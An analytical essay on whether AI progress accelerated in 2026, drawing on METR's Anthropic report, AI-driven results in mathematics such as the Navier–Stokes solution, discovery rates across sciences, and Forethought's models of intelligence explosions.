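Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's essay, reports some support for his argument from METR's interviews. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another was limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. The summary also covers Tadepalli's answers to two objections. The first is that his split of the acceleration between chips and AI assumes each extra chip costs the company about the same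 as the last. If the cost climbs steeply because the chips have to come from serving customers, Anthropic would have added fewer of them, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. Getting AI's share back to 80% would require the cost to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. The second is that Anthropic might have been slow to move chips into research. In that case it would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company that thinks about chips all the time.

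His argument lacks a direct measurement. He infers that research compute must have grown faster because it would have been sensible for Anthropic to do this. The public spending figures do not settle the question. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, but that spending includes the chips that serve customers. Fourfold growth every year would also have been part of the old pace of progress, so research compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than it did before. Anthropic's new measurements include how it divides its computing power, and with a few years of those figures, we could answer the question.

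There is also more than one way to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had given its researchers so much more to test, then neither increase would have happened without AI, and METR's 80% could be a fair description of the cause. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what comes next, because a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep quadrupling its AI researchers' compute whenever their productivity quadrupled. It could move chips from serving customers to research, but only until it had moved them all. After that, fourfold gains in labour would bring the twofold gains in the top row of the table.

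### A sceptic's reading of the trend

Six weeks before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at the public evidence in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and saw no runaway acceleration. He expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology ever has, but he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, of less than twofold.

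Naam argues that AI's contribution, however impressive by measures such as its share of the code, brings sharply diminishing returns in actual progress. He also points out that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up a steady pace. If ideas keep getting harder to find, better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

Cotra and Naam agree that research is getting harder. Cotra concludes that AI must already be helping enormously, since progress has doubled anyway, while Naam concludes that even enormous help produces only modest acceleration. Both could be right about 2026. They disagree about whether the next improvement in AI will speed up research more than the growing difficulty slows it, and a single year's doubling does not show whether it will.

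METR's report counts against Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration. He was working from public models, which alone give weaker evidence of it. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single step up when Claude Mythos Preview arrived and that the trend was otherwise unchanged. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, and they raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Naam did write that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the subject needed better data.

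The new data are still consistent with several different curves. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong posted versions of METR's graph redrawn by Claude Opus 5.5. One version, which fits quite well, has a sudden jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Another starts the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, and that slope is 1.69 times as steep. Some of the unnamed internal models appear on the same dates as public ones. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same models, and if so, they add less independent evidence than the number of points on the graph suggests.

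The rate of progress also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic's Opus models alone have recently gained almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for its larger Mythos models. Opus would soon overtake Mythos if both trends continued, so at least one of them has to change. dprkay suspects that Opus has been catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, which would make Opus's recent gains a poor guide to future progress.

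A different index might give a different answer. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not find out exactly how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and more long tasks that a model does alone, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the high end. A model that improved mainly at coding would then rise faster on Anthropic's index than on Epoch's. Todd would pay more attention to Anthropic's, because coding is the skill that feeds back into AI research. That is a sensible reason, but an index that emphasizes coding could accelerate while AI's other abilities did not.

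Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a method that should depend less on the judgment of whoever draws the trend line. For each of four measures of AI capability, the researchers fitted several kinds of curve to part of the data and checked which best predicted the rest. The candidates included a straight line and a hyperbola, which climbs towards infinity at a finite date. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The study appeared in April, too early to include most of the year that METR examined.

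### A jump or a rising rate

Reasoning models brought a speed-up almost exactly the size of the one METR estimates for Anthropic. Around April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster than before, according to Epoch AI. AI did very little AI research at the time, and the speed-up came from people finding a better way to train models. The length of task that AI could complete also began to grow about 40% faster that year.

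So the pace of progress can nearly double without a self-improvement loop, and it can do so once and then stop accelerating. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, around the time of that earlier speed-up, and METR could treat the next year and a half as having a single rate of progress. If AI coding tools resemble reasoning models in this respect, Anthropic has had a large one-time speed-up rather than the start of an intelligence explosion.

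In an explosion, the pace would have kept rising during the year and would still be rising now. METR's main estimate cannot show whether this happened, because it compares the average pace of one period with the average pace of another. If progress at Anthropic ran at 1.9 times the old rate all year, or at 1.5 times for six months and 2.3 times for the next six, the average would be 1.9 either way, and the models would end the year with the same score. At the halfway point, the two paths would differ by only about three points on the index, while Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points wide.

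dprkay leans towards the rising version, with a pace of about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and about 2 times only recently. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to super-exponential growth. But dprkay also says that the whole pattern may be noise, and lists ways in which the index itself could mislead, since people design new benchmarks in response to new models and train new models in response to benchmarks.

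METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of chips for experiments, and found no significant ones. This is evidence that the pace *could* keep rising, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. Tadepalli's less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic can always give its researchers more chips. A company still buying chips as fast as it can would not notice the limit that a fixed stock would impose.

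The public data therefore show that Anthropic's models have been improving faster than before, probably by somewhere between a third and three times, and that AI is a likely cause of much of the difference. They don't show whether the pace is still increasing. Another year of scores should help, at least if the effect is large. Anthropic's best models have recently gained about 29 points a year on the company's index. If they gain about 29 again, the speed-up was a one-time increase. If they gain 50 or 60 without unusually fast growth in either training or research compute, that would be strong evidence that better AI is speeding up the research that improves it.

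## What has AI done for fields that need experiments and fields that do not?

Anthropic's records cover one company working on one subject, but comparing whole fields can also show what sets the pace of discovery. If experiments set that pace, AI should have sped up mathematics much more than medicine. Mathematicians work almost entirely in words and symbols, and a computer can check a suitably written proof within hours, whereas drug researchers have to wait for patients to get better or worse. The laureate model and Amodei's list of things that intelligence has to wait for both imply a wide gap between the two fields.

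### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The best count of solved problems in mathematics is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by LessWrong contributor djbinder (2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months before December 2026, 32 of the top 100 were solved, during a wave of results by AI systems and by people who relied heavily on them. The previous record for a whole year was four.

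Those 32 are also more than the total for 1992 to 2025, when mathematicians resolved fewer than one of these problems a year on average. The recent rate, 64 a year, is about 70 times as high. Counting mentions favours old and famous problems, which are not always the most important. But many able people had tried the famous ones and failed, so AI was not just solving neglected problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spaced.

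Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures do not support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which might arise because one object is enough to refute a general claim and a computer can search through a great many.

OpenAI's release of 6 October has almost the same share. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and 21% were counterexamples. By 10 October, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. One computer-checked result limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which mathematicians had wanted for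 generations as a step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI had announced its best-known result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, a month earlier. These equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

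Under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid can reach infinite speed, at least if a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. An infinite force could easily produce infinite speed, so the difficulty was to make the speed come from the fluid's own motion. In the solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel so exactly that the force needed to balance them stays smooth.

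On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Some of the Navier–Stokes groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a similar question for a fluid without viscosity, and solved it. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important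 by an AI so far, by a significant margin, provided it held up.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Chan and colleagues treat half a million tokens as roughly one researcher's working day. By that measure, the agents did about a thousand years of one person's work in a hundredth of a year. They surely duplicated much of each other's work, so the real equivalent is smaller. Even so, this is the advantage that Aschenbrenner and others expected from copying AI systems. No university could put a thousand specialists in fluid equations on one problem for a year, because there are too few of them.

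It also cost "millions of dollars", according to OpenAI's executives (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price (Willison, 2026), and Navier–Stokes used a little over two-fifths of those tokens.

People made several of the important decisions, including which problems to work on, when to move the agents because one approach looked promising, and when to pool the groups' ideas. OpenAI also started after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related equations for almost a year with help from both companies' AI. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents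 saw the pair's work, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Willison wonders whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to set off a race to find it.

OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech and colleagues put the average computing time at about three hours per result, and the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each result.

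### A rising rate or a stock of old problems?

A rate of 64 problems a year cannot last long, because at most 68 of djbinder's top 100 remained open in December. At that rate, they would all be solved in about 13 months.

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in September that mathematics is mining its fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (Tao, 2026). People can always think of more problems, but he doubts that they can find good ones as quickly as the field uses them up. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, for example, but the answer would teach mathematicians nothing.

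The supply of unused techniques may be running down too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reported finding his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He called the solutions deeply creative. They also suggest that the literature contained methods that could solve famous problems, and that nobody had matched them to those problems. A system that has read everything has a large advantage in finding such matches, but the advantage shrinks as it uses up the good ones.

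*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an observer who pointed out that two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, had since solved one of the ten problems in their ordinary chat interfaces. Part of the burst therefore came from people asking existing systems questions they hadn't thought to ask before.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult, interesting problems, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, he changed 111 problems on the site from open to solved, though some had been solved years earlier. If AI leaves such a core in every field, the rate at which problems are solved will drop sharply once only the core remains.

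But a falling count would not prove that AI had stopped improving. Suppose each new model can solve a third of the problems its predecessors left unsolved. Out of 100 problems, the first model solves 33, the second 22 and the third 15, although each is better than the last. A rising count would also be ambiguous, because it might only mean that companies had released better models or spent more on mathematics.

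Progress in mathematics can speed itself up only if solving some problems makes others easier to solve. OpenAI's October release shows signs of this. It includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain common type, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Four more papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function.

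An intelligence explosion would also require the mathematics to improve the AI, and little of it seems to. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that computers perform constantly, but the gain is far too small to matter in practice. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once people or AI models understand them. The proofs could also help more directly, as training material. But OpenAI improved its agents halfway through the Navier–Stokes effort by switching to a version of the model with more training, and that improvement did not depend on the work on fluid equations. So far, the burst in mathematics looks more like a result of faster AI progress than a cause of it.

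Later data could show whether this is right. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is a list that AI models ranked by importance, and the ranks in its October edition will not change. It marks 238 of the 500 as open and 243 more as open with some special cases solved. Researchers could record what share of the remaining problems each generation of models solves, and how much computing that takes. They would also need to follow new problems and judge how much each one matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes an attempt to make such judgments with the help of mathematicians. If the burst of results came mostly from solving a backlog of old problems, the number of important results should fall until it matches the supply of good new questions. If progress in mathematics has begun to drive further progress, new theories should produce important new questions, and the time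 from question to answer should keep shrinking.

A more informative, controlled test would run a pre-burst model twice on the problems that are still open, once with access to the 2026 results and once without. If the results helped it a great deal, mathematical results would be speeding up further discoveries. If only newer models did better, the speedup would come from AI development.

### Three kinds of discovery on a computer

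*How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note from METR, compares discovery rates across several fields and looks for changes in the trend around January 2026. METR used AI agents to collect the data and warned that mistakes probably remained.

In cybersecurity, the number of disclosed software flaws has risen sharply. Developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed nine security flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number went from six in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit rose much more slowly. By one firm's figures, it grew 10% from one half-year to the next, while the number of disclosed flaws grew 45%. This may be because attackers take months to exploit a flaw, or because many of the new ones aren't worth exploiting.

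METR thought that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the evidence was weak. AI had helped to solve only three problems from five well-known lists. The number of new combinatorics papers had roughly doubled between January and July, which shows that people were writing more, but not necessarily discovering more. The autumn results have since settled whether progress has accelerated.

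Surprisingly, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven measures of optimisation, which means making programs faster or more efficient. The measures included the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest. AI had contributed to two of the seven, including a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible on a set of pictures called CIFAR-10. AI set the latest recognised record in that contest, cutting the time by about 23%, to roughly two seconds, but people had made gains of that size before.

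This counts against the claim that experiments set the pace of progress. An experiment in these contests takes two seconds, and a computer scores the result. If waiting were the main obstacle, AI should have transformed optimisation as thoroughly as mathematics. METR suggests that people may have spent much less on AI for these contests than on finding security flaws, or that AI may be worse at the work. Another possibility is that contestants had already found most of the large gains. Each second they removed left less time to save, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was as valuable in 2026 as in 1926.

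Secrecy might also explain it. Companies publish proofs for prestige but have good reason to keep a better training method to themselves. METR raised this possibility in August, and later found a doubled pace inside Anthropic, which makes the explanation more plausible.

### Where the waiting is real

AI can save laboratory scientists time without making their experiments any shorter. Suppose it does eight hours of the work in a scientist's 40-hour week. If she spent all the saved time on research, she would get a quarter more done, provided she wasn't held up waiting for experiments.

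If they did not, the bottleneck would move to testing and checking, and she would collect hypotheses faster than her laboratory could test them. The backlog would be a problem only if it contained good hypotheses, and its growth would not prove that it did, because AI may also make mediocre ones so easy to produce that people write down more of them.

Studies of published papers suggest more activity but no clear rise in discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) analysed papers from a large preprint server. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI itself, but individual papers did not contain more results than before, measured by their figures, tables and theorems. Physics World describes a study of 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences, including chemistry and medicine. Scientists who used AI were more productive and advanced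 faster in their careers, but research as a whole concentrated on a narrower range of subjects.

The gap between these fields and mathematics could have causes other than slow experiments. AI is probably better at mathematics than at biology, because computers can check mathematical answers, which lets companies train models on enormous numbers of them. Laboratory results also take longer to appear, so a good idea from 2026 may not show up in any statistics until 2029.

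A drug in its final tests is a cleaner case, because most of the thinking is done. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026, four days after OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large study that normally comes before approval. Insilico calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. That is at least 300 times as long as the agents needed, and a smarter model could do little to shorten it.

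Intelligence could still have helped earlier by finding a better drug. If one drug improves patients' health by twice as much as another, researchers need only about a quarter as many patients to show that it works, so they can recruit them sooner. But if the disease takes a year to get noticeably worse, each patient still has to spend about a year in the trial. Rare side effects may also show up only in a large trial.

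### Robots and simulations

Laboratories could become much faster. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses AI systems that help to design experiments and test hypotheses. If connected to laboratory robots, such systems could also carry out many of the experiments. Robots can work at night and repeat a procedure exactly. They can also run many tests at once, which saves time even when each test would normally depend on the result of the previous one.

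Suppose a biologist wants to find the highest safe dose of a drug for a cell culture, out of 1,024 possible doses, and each test takes a week. If she tests one dose at a time, she can start in the middle and halve the range each week. A robot that tests three doses at once can cut the range to a quarter each week.

| Doses tested at once | Weeks needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
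| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

The robot can finish ten times as fast, but only by running about a hundred times as many tests. Beyond that, adding robots doesn't help, because the cells still take a week to respond. Running many tests suits AI well, since a system with plenty of ideas can fill every place in the machine. The approach helps less when the next experiment depends on something nobody had thought to look for.

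Simulation could remove some of the waiting. The program AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, while measuring it in a laboratory may take months. If a simulation could also predict what a drug does to a liver, researchers could reject most bad drugs before testing them on anyone. However, AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. No comparable data exists for most of what happens in a human body, and robots would probably have to collect it first. Even good equations do not eliminate the need for tests. Engineers have had the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century but still test model aircraft in wind tunnels.

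Robots and simulations would therefore help early research most. They could bring many more promising drugs to the stage rentosertib has reached, but regulators would still want to see what happens to patients.

### Where AI research fits

AI research has some of the features of mathematics and some of those of a laboratory science.

| Field | How people test a result | Usual wait | What is scarce |
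|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Check the proof | Hours, if a computer does it | Good problems, and chips to run the AI |
| AI research | Train a model and measure it | Seconds to months | Chips, for both the AI and the experiments |
| Laboratory biology | Run an experiment on cells or animals | Days to months | Equipment, staff and time |
| Medicine | Treat patients and follow them | Years | Patients and time |

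Like mathematics, AI research takes place on computers, so a system that works only in text can run experiments without anyone's help. But a new training method has to be tried on a real model, while a proof only has to be worked out and checked. When OpenAI moved thousands of agents to Navier–Stokes, it could use nearly all of their chips for reasoning. A company that did the same for AI research would have to reserve many of its chips for testing the agents' ideas, and estimates conflict on how much this would slow it down.

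The wait also depends on the question. A change to a small image classifier takes seconds to test. If an idea's benefit appears only in a full three-month training run, one test takes about 25 times as long as the whole search for the Navier–Stokes solution and occupies a large share of the company's chips. The more reliably small experiments predict how large models will behave, the more AI research resembles mathematics rather than medicine.

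Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a treatment for scarred lungs, a better training method improves the AI system that looks for the next method. Gains in AI research can therefore build on each other, even if they arrive more slowly than the 2026 results in mathematics.

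## How fast and how far could an acceleration go?

A better training method speeds up AI research only after somebody has used it to train a model. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the "generation time", a term epidemiologists use for the time between one infection and the next.

The continuous model, in which progress accelerates when r is above 1, has no generation time. Every small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one, so modelled progress can become infinite at a finite date. Forethought's main result is that this kind of growth is much harder to get when improvement comes in separate steps.

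Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. If the system instead improves once a year, adding A² each time, A is only 2 after one year. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This growth is still super-exponential, but A never becomes infinite, because there are finitely many yearly steps before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

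### Loops that get shorter

Growth in steps can reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. In it, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, all of them together take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky later made a similar argument about chip design.

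Now suppose no loop can take less than three months. The fourth doubling and every later one then take three months each. By the end of year 4, computers have doubled in speed only five times, making them 32 times as fast, and growth is exponential from then on. The table shows the effect of other minimums.

| Shortest possible loop | Doublings by the end of year 4 | Total speed-up by then | Doublings in year 5 |
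|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 32 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 | 12 |
| 1 day | 11 | 2,048 | 365 |
| No minimum | Infinitely many | Infinite | – |

All four rows are identical for the first three years and nine months, so anyone measuring progress during that time would see the pattern of singular growth, whatever the minimum turned out to be.

Forethought also works out how quickly the loops have to shrink. If T₁ is the generation time of the first loop and ΔA₁ is the amount it adds to capability, A reaches infinity at a finite date only when both of these hold:

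T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

Loops that take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail the first condition because their total time grows without limit. After ten years, each loop would take only about 43 minutes, but A would never become infinite, however much each loop added. The second condition is easier to meet, because each loop can add less than the one before as long as the total gain grows without limit.

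The doubling time depends on both the generation time and how much each loop achieves. In the A² example, doublings speed up even though every loop takes a year.

Feedback loops in AI development vary widely in length. Forethought estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The short loops are unlikely to produce runaway progress by themselves. An agent that keeps rewriting its own software may find some improvements, but the underlying model stays the same, so the gains should soon run out.

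A company can also use better algorithms to shorten its training runs. But if an improvement halves the computing needed for training, the company must choose between training the same model in half the time and training a better model in the same time.

### Four phases and several ceilings

Forethought thinks that if generation times have a minimum, an intelligence explosion could go through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, generation times get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

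The third phase is exponential only if each loop improves capability by the same percentage. Growth would be linear if each loop added a fixed amount, and it would stay super-exponential if the percentage kept rising, as in the A² example, even with loops of constant length. Forethought finds a constant percentage quite plausible but offers no measurements to support it.

Some of the limits that could end the acceleration would allow far more progress than others. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system for long. The energy available in the solar system sets a tighter limit, since the Sun is only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars. The best possible silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms. The acceleration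 could also stop much earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

Training data may be the most important limit on how capable a verbally superintelligent system could become. Forethought expects the available data to lack a lot of information, especially what people cannot easily put into words. A system might therefore become superb at AI research and still know little of what an experienced surgeon knows by touch. Intelligence explosions could also end at different levels of ability, depending on which limit they reached first.

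### Why measurements can mislead

Forethought warns that nobody can confirm or rule out singular growth from measurements over a limited period, because the two conditions concern every future loop. Even rising growth rates do not prove that growth is singular. If capability grew 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would never reach infinity. Forethought still counts strong returns over some period as limited evidence for an explosion. It also suggests tracking how far generation times can fall, perhaps by requiring companies to report them.

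This warning matters less for the question of whether models will become a thousand times as capable within two years. The answer depends only on the next few loops, and recent measurements are a better guide to those than to the infinite future.

The choice of measure can also create a singularity where nothing dramatic has happened. METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, is somewhat like the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a system makes ten mistakes in every 100 hours of work, and its developers eliminate one of the ten each month, the average time between mistakes rises from 10 hours to 100 hours after nine months and becomes infinite after ten, even though the developers worked at a constant rate.

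| Month | Mistakes per 100 hours | Average hours between mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 50 |
| 9 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | Infinite |

The middle column falls at a steady pace, while the right-hand column rises sharply to infinity in month ten. By then, the system is perfectly reliable at this kind of work, but it may still be expensive, slow to learn or very bad at harder tasks. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model could do the kinds of task in METR's test without failing.

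Putting the numbers on a logarithmic scale is less of a problem. It can change whether progress seems to speed up, but it doesn't change the date on which a quantity would reach infinity.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used time horizons to predict when AI would take over all of a company's coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that one of the group's forecasters had cut his estimate of the necessary horizon from three years to one. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group was looking for other methods because it was unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would.

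Different tests can also give different results for the same period. The Epoch AI study found acceleration in three of four measures, but not in WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated on training models for such conditions, which may be why progress on it did not speed up. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models arrived, so it could have missed a change in pace.

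### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to quantify the whole process. Its model starts when a company has AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, while the stock of chips stays the same. The model simulates progress many times, drawing four inputs at random from wide ranges.

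| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, allowing for fixed experiment compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress when the number of AI researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The first input comes from surveys of AI researchers and a calculation. In the calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them all think 30 times as fast multiplies this by 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. Speed helps more than numbers because extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Forethought lowers the middle value to 8 to be cautious, since less capable AI will probably have made the easiest improvements.

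The room for improvement is the most speculative input. Forethought assumes that training the first such AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime of learning. It then lists ways to learn more efficiently than a brain, such as studying only relevant material or learning for much longer than a human life. It estimates that training efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and 10,000 trillion in total. The largest gain it found on record was about a hundredfold over three years.

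Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in at least ten. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, and half of that progress came from more computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, all progress has to come from software, so software would have to improve six times as fast as it did recently to fit three years into one, and 20 times as fast to fit in ten.

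Most of the one-year estimates follow from the first speed-up alone. The last column of the next table shows how often that speed-up would be large enough if the pace then stayed constant. This column is not from Forethought.

| Progress achieved | Time taken | Forethought's model | First speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
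| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, feedback hardly changes the odds, because progress speeds up in some simulations and slows down in others. But it doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months. The 60% is therefore mostly an estimate of how much 900 times the labour would help at the start, not the probability that progress would keep accelerating.

The other inputs matter more for the extreme outcomes. According to Forethought, ten years' progress in one year is likely only if software is very far from its limits and returns stay high until it gets close to them. Thirty years' progress in one year would take either efficiency gains far above the top of Forethought's range or a fundamentally new kind of AI.

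All these results assume that extra labour can always partly make up for a lack of experiments. If a shortage of computing power capped research at 5.7 times its original speed, as in one of the earlier cases, software could never average the sixfold pace needed to fit three years of progress into one. More efficient AI models might raise the cap by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but modelling this would still require a different equation.

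The model also starts with a sudden jump, while real companies have been automating research gradually. Forethought tried a version in which the speed-up builds over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32%. That version started earlier, when software was further from its limits, so it assumed higher returns and more room for improvement. The results hardly changed in another version, which made training runs shorter as progress accelerated. But its formula sets no minimum length for a training run, and in a later paper Forethought expects such a minimum to end the super-exponential phase.

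### What forecasters expect, and when

Five days after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

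Several methods give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. Most rely on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports are too high, several of the dates are too early.

The group's dates have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, and colleagues report that by April 2026 he had moved his own date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three months before the November update, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report. It was reasonable for the group to revise its forecasts, but a model that gave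 such a low probability to what the group now infers about 2026 may be a poor guide to 2027.

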